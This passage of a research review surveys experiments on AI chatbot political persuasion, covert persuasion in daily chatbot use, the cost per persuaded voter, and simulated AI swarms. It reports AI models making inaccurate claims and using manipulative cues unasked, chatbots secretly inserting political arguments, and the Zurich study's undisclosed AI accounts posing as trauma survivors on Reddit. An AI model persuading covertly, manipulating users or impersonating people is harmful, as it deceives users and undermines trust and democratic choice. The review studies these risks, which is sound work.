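The falsehoods probably did not make the chatbots more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not help it persuade people. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that Rand suspects a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

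If so, developers may be able to limit the damage. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate successful conversations, the share of claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points. Persuasion stayed about the same, so a developer who wanted only to persuade would have no reason to train models this way.

### How long the effect lasts

A month after the conversation, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In a 2025 experiment on college tuition, Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the shift in a broader measure of immigration attitudes remained after five weeks. About a third of their participants did not answer the later survey, which leaves some room for error. Still, these results suggest that people do more than humour the chatbot and forget the conversation by the next day. A campaign would lose much, but not all, of the benefit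 of a conversation held a month before polling day.

### Changing minds about candidates

Voters may hold firmer opinions about candidates than about obscure policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change opinions about candidates. About two months before the 2024 US election, they assigned 2,306 Americans to chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

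The difference between countries may come from how much people already knew. Most Americans had heard about Trump for years, so a chatbot could tell them little new. This explanation would fit the other experiments, where information was important, but it is still a guess.

A shift of 3.9 points would change few votes by itself. A Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on a scale where 100 means full support for Harris will still vote for Trump. However, the shift is about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that about a third of the effect lasted a month.

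Facts were again important, since the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people agreed with this assessment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers had instructed the models to be respectful and fact-based. So telling a model to be fact-based does not ensure that voters on both sides get equally reliable information.

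### Chatbots against advertisements and skilled people

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and films of human advocates were about equally persuasive. Three members of that team got a different result when they tested newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. On in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a short campaign-style video raised it by 13.5.

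This direct comparison covers one issue and the four models in the first experiment. The researchers also meant to test advertisements about the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page. They instead used a figure from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the advertisements. The second experiment, which used newer models, did not include advertisements.

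Video seems to have stayed about as effective while the chatbots improved. In 2025, the chatbots and a three-minute film each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, and the 2026 video, which lasted a minute at most, had almost the same effect. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the chatbots' improvement to the models' growing general ability, but the instructions and the amount of text also changed. In 2025 the chatbots were told to build rapport, listen and show compassion, an approach close to the deep canvassing that worked badly for Hackenburg's team. They wrote about 260 to 280 words per conversation, compared with 614 in the first 2026 experiment. Better models, different instructions and more text could each explain the result. Testing a 2025 model with the 2026 instructions would help separate these explanations.

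The experiments also disagree about facts. Chen, Kalla and Le gave half of the chatbots the same information-heavy instruction that had worked best in Hackenburg's study, and it brought no overall advantage. The second experiment produced these increases in support for the chatbot's side, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
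| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The loss for GPT is more convincing because GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with the information instruction in the first experiment, where its effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

To find out why, the researchers had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. Conversations that used this strategy had the largest changes in opinion, while explicit sources and numbers made almost no difference. Perhaps the information instruction steered GPT-5 away from its most effective strategy. But a chatbot may also wait until someone is starting to agree before suggesting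 a phone call, in which case the agreement causes the suggestion. According to Vargiu and Nai, Lin and colleagues found that explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies. Researchers could test whether calls to action change opinions by choosing at random which conversations include one.

A conversation with a person is a closer comparison for a chatbot than a video is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who typed into the same kind of chat window. The strongest of these people were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues they would argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points, and the AI moved participants by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

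The AI also wrote much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation that quantity matters, because the researchers changed the quantity themselves. It also suggests that the AI's advantage might shrink in a spoken conversation, where it could not say several times as many words as a person in the same time.

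### From opinions to actions

To affect an election, a campaign has to change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants had to enter their name and email address, and those who gave up halfway did not count as having signed. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

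More demanding requests had smaller effects. In the first experiment, participants who talked with a persuasive chatbot gave the campaign group about 8 pence more of their bonus than the comparison group did. Participants could also raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked with the chatbot clicked 2.3 more times. The effect on clicks depended partly on a single petition.

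Surprisingly, how much a method changed people's opinions did not predict how much it changed their behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These correlations compare methods, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. With so few methods, the researchers could also have missed a moderate correlation.

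The results for information make the finding more credible. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while most of the additional signatures came from people who had.

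Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes opinions, from mobilisation, which gets people to act. An influence operation could therefore bring sympathisers onto the streets without changing any opinions, and an experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this. Signing a petition takes only a minute, however, and it is still unclear whether a chatbot that can get someone to sign one could also get them to a polling station.

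### Manipulation and its success

Some ways of persuading people are worse than others even if they have the same effect. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh for themselves. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting information.

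The researchers separately measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people and how often it changed their beliefs or behaviour. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for experiments on public policy, finance and health. For the policy conversations, another AI searched each of Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attacks on an outside group.

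Some participants chatted with a Gemini model instructed to use these cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. Others chatted with one that had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate anyone, and was told not to deceive or invent facts. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the first chatbot's replies and 8.8% of the second's, so the model sometimes used them without being asked.

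On public policy, both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition. Neither had a detectable effect on donations. The openly manipulative version was no more successful than the other, though it used manipulative cues more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, and attacks on an outside group with more. These correlations may not be causal, since a chatbot might appeal to fear when a person is already resisting.

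A company therefore cannot tell how persuasive its model is by counting manipulative phrases, though the count can reveal failed attempts to manipulate that a test of persuasion alone would miss. Testing in one country is also not enough. On public policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign or donate, which also suggests that opinions and actions can change separately.

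### Is persuasion with true claims a harm?

A chatbot that changes minds with accurate facts might not be harming democracy. Democracies depend on people trying to persuade each other, and voters who change their minds after learning something relevant about the minimum wage have done what citizens should do. This is rational persuasion by the standard of Akbulut and colleagues. Vargiu and Nai find it encouraging that people responded to politeness and evidence, which are often lacking in human politics. The chatbots could also argue for either side, so if rival campaigns both used them, the effects might largely cancel out.

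One objection is that true claims can still mislead. A chatbot could list every real drawback of a higher minimum wage and never mention a benefit. Rand says of his own experiments that accurate arguments "can still mislead by omission". Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, argues that the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. When a chatbot makes more than 20 claims in a nine-minute conversation, the listener also cannot check them all and accepts most on trust, even if they are accurate.

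This objection also applies to human campaigners. Few advertisements mention the other side's best argument, and most people do not consider them a threat to democracy for that reason. But one AI can produce more material and hold more conversations at once than a human campaigner can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues worry that contests could depend on access to the most capable AI, letting a campaign with the weaker case beat one with better human advocates. Vargiu and Nai also ask who controls the capacity to persuade.

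On balance, the objection about control is stronger than the one about omission. Voters can correct for a one-sided argument if they know who is making it and also hear from the other side. This is much harder if one company or government decides which side every popular chatbot favors, even if the chatbots' claims are all true. A threat model based on accurate persuasion should therefore specify what prevents the other side from answering, because otherwise it may describe an ordinary election campaign.

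### What paid, attentive participants cannot show

The people in all these experiments have agreed to take part and expect payment. The chatbot has their attention for several minutes, with no interruption from an opponent, friend or news report. The experiments also end before the other side can reply, so they cannot show how much of an effect would survive a real campaign.

Participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put some on guard, but others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg's team found similar results after adjusting their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education. This adjustment doesn't correct for the fact that many voters are busier or less interested in politics than people who are paid to take surveys.

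Survey experiments could also understate the danger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that participants usually use an unfamiliar chatbot once, while people use their own chatbots for months and may come to trust them. A company could insert the same argument into many conversations without announcing it. When the researchers tried this for eight weeks, opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with 0.36 for a single open attempt in a survey.

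## Persuasion in everyday chatbot use and what it costs

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. These off-topic replies were hard to miss, but a more careful company could have its chatbot add a mild political argument only where it fitted the subject, and users might never notice. Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week field experiment to test how well this would work.

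### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers built their own chatbot service with web search, voice conversations and file uploads, like commercial products. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences so that the chatbot would feel familiar. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

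The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- Covert persuasion (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the participant's own view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- No persuasion (1,106 people): the chatbot worked normally.
- One open conversation (632 people): the chatbot worked normally for eight weeks. In the final survey, a chatbot then openly argued against the participant's view, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

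A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, without conditions. The researchers chose it because people should be easy to persuade about it. Few Americans hold fixed opinions on it, politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs or money. AI companies also have some interest in it, since a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

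| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is small, and the experiment barely detected it. The plausible range is zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test for movement in only one direction. The one-point change in support could easily be chance. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks also showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up. This is somewhat reassuring, because repetition was one of the main reasons to think a chatbot in daily use might be more persuasive than a stranger in a survey.

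### Why rare exposure explains only part of the gap

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, but it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

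The obvious explanation for the small effect is that too few people got the message. The data allow a check. Some mentions were so hedged that they did not argue the intended side, so the researchers counted only participants who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot did. Being in the covert group raised the share of such participants by 51 percentage points. If these conversations were the only way the chatbot could change opinions, the average effect on the people it reached was:

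0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The open conversation was about ten times as effective overall, and missing exposure explains a factor of two, so something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

Much of this is probably because the message was weak. In covert conversations, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words and appeared in the middle of an answer about something else. In open conversations, the median was 212 words. Arguments against basic income often began by conceding its benefits. The survey experiments found that people respond to the amount of information they get, and a passing remark contains very little.

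Forgetting may explain some of the rest. Among participants whose chats gave a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Among all those who had an opening in the last seven days, it was 0.087. Who had a recent opening depended on what participants chose to talk about, so the pattern is only suggestive.

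The two AI models behind the service were persuasive enough in a separate test with 1,000 paid survey participants, where a single conversation changed opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. In July, the team had also tried out covert instructions on the service by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot praised social media's effects on mental health to some participants and gave others a balanced account. The praise moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and the effect was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

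Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure meant more persuasion. They used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against an effect of exposure, because if each persuasive conversation added the same small amount, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment was too small to detect.

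A company that wanted a larger effect would therefore need to argue at greater length and more often, which users would be more likely to notice.

### What users noticed, and the limits of the experiment

Users noticed even the restrained version a little. Compared with people whose chatbot worked normally, those in the covert group were more likely to say it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11). The covert instructions reduced people's willingness to keep using the chatbot about three times as much as they changed opinions about basic income, which looks like a bad trade for a company that depends on subscriptions.

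But the participants did not use the chatbot less or report trusting it less. Use is a poor test because the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work and has years of history stored in it may also put up with some bias.

The researchers think several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The issue was obscure, the payments kept people talking, and the researchers changed the service to create more openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. Other features may have made persuasion harder. The chatbot's instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers did not use post-training to make it more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks when the persuasion began, and they knew the study might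 expose them to persuasive material. A company could also favour biased sources in its chatbot's web searches, which the experiment did not test.

The experiment also does not show how long the covert effect would last. The team had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Taken at face value, an effect of one percentage point among ten million users amounts to 100,000 people, enough to decide a close contest. The estimate is too uncertain for that figure to be reliable, and it comes from people who were paid to chat every week about whatever they liked. But the possible scale explains why the paper doesn't call AI persuasion harmless.

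### How often people talk to chatbots about elections

A chatbot that waits for a chance to persuade users depends on them to raise a relevant topic. On the researchers' service, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. About 0.7% concerned the midterm elections, although these were one to three months away.

Commercial use looked similar at the time. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 25.

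These shares rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity made up just over 1% of use across the company's products in the weeks before the 2024 election, although that figure covers more than American users of the consumer app.

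The late rise matters because the effects of persuasion fade, and the effect of a biased answer on Election Day only has to last until the user votes.

Most users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, including judicial races and ballot measures. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* cites a July New York Times report that voters were photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them in. A biased chatbot could probably do the most damage in these less prominent contests, because a voter who has never heard of either candidate for a judgeship has little information to check its answer against. Lin and colleagues, who tested chatbots that argued for presidential candidates, also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts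 ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

Claude's users may not be typical. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined conversations with Grok and conversations donated by ChatGPT users, and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Most of the political queries were also factual questions.

Surveys count people instead of conversations. In mid-October, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Only 8% said they were, although about half of American adults use chatbots for something (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). An earlier survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% got news from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the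 2026 Election?* describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Perhaps some of them never did, or had not yet done so by mid-October.

The 8% and the 0.51% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. A person who has 200 conversations with a chatbot and asks about the election in one of them counts fully in the survey but adds very little to the share of conversations. For a threat model, the survey gives a rough upper limit on how many people a biased chatbot could reach through election questions, and the usage data show how few chances it would have to influence each of them. Neither covers the AI summaries above search results, which many people see without opening a chatbot.

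### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign or a foreign government that doesn't own a popular chatbot has a different problem, since it has to pay to attract people to one of its own. Chen and colleagues estimated in May 2025 what this would cost. Their model is a single division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure ÷ persuasion effect

For chatbots, they used the results of an advertising campaign on Meta that offered people no payment. It cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. This is $3.63 per conversation, and running the AI model added about 5 cents. They assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their survey experiment, about five percentage points:

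chatbot: $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

They compared this with advertisements on YouTube that viewers cannot skip. Political professionals told them that 1,000 showings cost about $50 in the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents each. A film of a human advocate had also raised support by about five points after five weeks. But people in a survey have to watch the film and know that they should pay attention, while people on YouTube can look away. The researchers therefore assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive outside the survey:

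advertisement: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

By this calculation, persuading people with the chatbot is cheaper. When Chen and colleagues paid people to talk to it, the cost per vote was lower still, at $53 through Meta and $48 through Prolific. The $53 figure is rather low because it includes people who wrote only one message. Counting only those who wrote at least two raises it to about $73.

The comparison depends almost entirely on the 1%. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect an advertisement would keep in real use. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, and the median was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer for advertisements and left the chatbot's effect uncut. With the median, the result is very different:

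advertisement: $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

So the advertisement goes from costing a third more than the chatbot to costing about a tenth as much. The table shows the result of cutting both effects by the same amount.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.67 | $123 |
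| 14% (median) | $7 | $526 |
| 1% (lowest) | $100 | $7,360 |

Chen and colleagues compare the advertisement in the bottom row with the chatbot in the top row. Within any one row, the chatbot costs about 74 times as much as the advertisement. The two have the same effect in the survey, so this ratio is the cost of attracting someone to a conversation divided by the cost of showing them an advertisement.

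There are reasons to reduce the estimated effect of advertisements more than the chatbot's. The 1% figure for advertisements is based on field experiments, which often find that campaigns have minimal effects, and on experts' tendency to be overconfident about what persuades people. Someone who answers a chatbot is also clearly paying attention, while someone who sees an advertisement may not be. But leaving the chatbot's effect unreduced is hard to justify, since people recruited through Meta engaged less than survey participants did. For the chatbot to be cheaper, it has to keep at least 74% of its effect even if advertisements keep only 1% of theirs. If advertisements keep 14%, a chatbot conversation would have to raise support by more than 50 percentage points.

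Newer models are more persuasive, but not by enough to close this gap. The immediate effect of models on support for the tuition policy rose from about 13 percentage points in 2025 to 20 in 2026. If the larger effect fades at the same rate, nearly eight points would remain after five weeks, and the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to about $48. This estimate still assumes that the effect is as large in real use as in the survey.

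Other inputs are uncertain too. According to Google's figures, 1,000 showings cost between $2.70 and $8.10, which would make advertisements cheaper still. But the five-point effect comes from a three-minute film, which is much longer than most campaign advertisements. In a second experiment, advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as the chatbot, but the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

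Advertisements are also easier to expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach an estimated 42 million people, which would win 21,000 votes if 1% of the survey effect remains and 294,000 if 14% does. Under this model, an outside group has little reason for now to replace its advertisements with a chatbot. Campaigns that build their own chatbots face the same difficulty in attracting users.

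The company behind a popular chatbot pays almost nothing to show users another persuasive message, because they already use the chatbot. This removes the main cost in the model. The remaining limits are how often a suitable conversation arises, how much persuasion the company can add without anyone noticing, and how many customers it would lose if people noticed.

### When the subjects do not know

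Velez and colleagues asked for participants' consent at the start and told them they might encounter persuasive information. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia reviewed the plan and exempted it from full review. The participants did not know which subject the chatbot would push, or when. This was a compromise, since even a general warning may have put some of them on guard.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. In some comments, the AI pretended to be someone with a personal stake in the argument, such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another AI model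 first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their Reddit history.

When a comment changes a forum user's mind, the user awards the commenter a "delta." In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

The forum's moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers contacted them in March, and told members on 26 April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented and that the accounts had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content. They also noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

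The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. They argued that the public needed to know what malicious groups could already do, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. An ethics committee at the university had warned them that the project was exceptionally challenging and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

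The need for realism does not justify this design, although the argument has some force because people behave differently when they expect persuasion. A survivor of sexual violence may tell a fellow survivor things they would not tell a stranger, and here the fellow survivor did not exist. The study also gave members less reason to trust one another, and a forum like this one depends on that trust. The research was supposed to help prevent these same harms.

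The experiment also gave the public little usable evidence. Other researchers cannot properly check the result because no paper was published. The forum attracts people who have asked for counterarguments, so the experiment could not show how often AI would persuade people who had not asked for them. The human comments came from whoever happened to reply, not from random assignment, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the AI from other differences between the comments.

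Velez and colleagues ran a realistic test with much less harm to participants by getting consent in advance, choosing a low-stakes topic and using a chatbot that did not pretend to be human. This approach is harder to use with a crowd of AI accounts posing as independent people, because everyone who reads their posts becomes a subject, including people who never agreed to take part. Researchers who study such crowds have therefore mostly built artificial social networks to test them in.

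## Simulations and exercises with coordinated AI accounts

An AI swarm consists of many AI-run accounts that coordinate, adapt to responses and pose as independent people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how a swarm might work and how it could affect an election. *Science* published it in 2026. The paper's 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa.

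### How a swarm differs from older automated accounts

Operators of older botnets, or networks of automated accounts, usually scheduled the same slogan across many accounts and relied on volume to push it up a platform's rankings. Because the accounts behaved similarly, platforms could find them by looking for patterns that independent people would be unlikely to produce.

Each account in a swarm keeps the same identity and remembers its earlier conversations, so it could belong to a community for months before raising a political subject. The accounts share a goal but vary their tone and wording. With little human supervision, they adjust to replies, likes and changes in what the platform promotes. They can also work on several platforms at once.

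Together these abilities could create a false consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think. If someone's neighbours, fellow parents and fellow football fans all appear to doubt that officials count votes honestly, the doubt starts to seem reasonable, even if nobody has offered a good argument for it. A swarm could create this impression by placing different accounts in each community. It might change people's sense of what others believe before it changes their own beliefs.

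The deception works because agreement is good evidence only when people judge independently. Suppose eleven people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they decide independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If one of them controls eleven accounts, the majority of those accounts is right 60% of the time, or less if that person lies. A reader who doesn't know that one person controls the accounts will trust their agreement too much.

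### What the evidence covers so far

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the ways swarms could harm democracy as "conditional claims". They document that language models can write credible propaganda, that chatbots have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, and that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has also copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI models will learn from them. None of these documented cases is a swarm. They project that one operator could run thousands of personas and millions of small experiments on what persuades people. In their most extreme projection, swarms spread so much doubt about courts and election officials that the public accepts a postponed election.

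In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run operations together first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement while AI supplies volume, translation and lasting personas. They also propose a testable definition of a swarm as several agents with persistent roles or identities that coordinate, adapt and divide tasks among themselves. The definition leaves out persuasiveness and harm, so researchers have to measure those separately.

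Russia's human-run Twitter campaign in 2016 is a useful baseline. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI can overcome the limits of cost and speed that held back such campaigns. But the Russian campaign also had poor reach, which cheaper posts alone would not fix.

### Can AI agents coordinate without a human planner?

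In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a small imitation of Twitter with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, and half of these users leaned towards the campaign's views. Each run lasted 50 rounds, in which the agents could post, comment, re-share and follow one another.

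In the simplest version, the operators had only a common goal. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. In the most organised version, they also privately discussed what had worked and agreed on a strategy every five rounds.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammates named | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
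| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

The operators promoted one another heavily even without a list of teammates. If they had chosen accounts at random, only about 18% of their re-shares would have gone to other operators, who made up 9 of the 49 accounts available to each. They probably found each other through the hashtag, which nobody else was using at first.

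Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling agents who their teammates were worked almost as well as having them hold discussions, which would mean that a swarm needs no central planner. However, they write in an appendix that the instructions naming the teammates also told the agents to coordinate, so the names alone may not explain the improvement.

The effect on the audience is less certain. The researchers ran each version only three times, and in the simplest version the share of posts with the hashtag varied widely between runs. Better coordination brought more re-shares but did not spread engagement across a wider range of users. An agent may also repeat a hashtag without supporting the candidate.

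### Are four accounts more persuasive than one?

A swarm might be influential because it has many accounts or because people see many of its posts. These are hard to separate in real campaigns because an operator with more accounts usually posts more. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, kept exposure equal. In each trial, 12 AI agents spent six rounds discussing a question such as whether platforms should label AI content. From the second round on, every agent under attack saw four ordinary posts and one hostile post in each round. The hostile posts came from one account in some trials and four in others, but both attacks produced 60 views of hostile posts (12 agents × 5 rounds).

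Using four accounts brought no reliable advantage over using one. On a scale from −3 to +3, four accounts moved opinions 0.06 points more than one account did in the main group of models, and 0.04 points less in a group of larger models. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers had fixed their method in advance and ran 448 trials, half of them with an attack, so they probably would have detected a large advantage.

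This experiment only partly tests false consensus, because agents saw at most one hostile post at a time, always alongside four ordinary ones. A swarm that filled most of a discussion could have a much larger effect. Still, the experiment suggests that a threat model should specify how often people would see the swarm's posts, because the number of accounts may be a poor measure of the danger.

### A student competition to sway an election

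In 2025 the University of New South Wales ran Capture the Narrative, a four-week competition in which students built bots for an invented social network. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) reports that 108 teams from 18 Australian universities took part, each running up to 40 bots. The organisers divided the teams between Victor Hawthorne and Marina Castillo, the two main candidates for president of the fictional Republic of Kingston. The voters were 4,000 AI citizens who read and wrote posts before voting. The teams' bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything posted on the platform.

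Hawthorne won with 51.28% of the vote, according to UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025). Hammond Pearce, who led the competition, then reran the election without the bots, and Castillo won with 50.5%. He concluded that "the bots swung the election".

The difference is about 1.8 percentage points, or roughly 70 of the 4,000 voters. A single rerun can't show that the bots caused it, because the citizens changed their minds partly at random and the result would vary even with the same posts. If every vote were a coin toss, two runs would typically differ by about one percentage point. Most citizens had political leanings, which should make chance differences smaller, but they also influenced one another, which could make them larger. Running both versions many times would show how much of the difference came from the bots. That would still be the net effect of two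 opposing groups of bots, and one group acting alone might have a larger effect.

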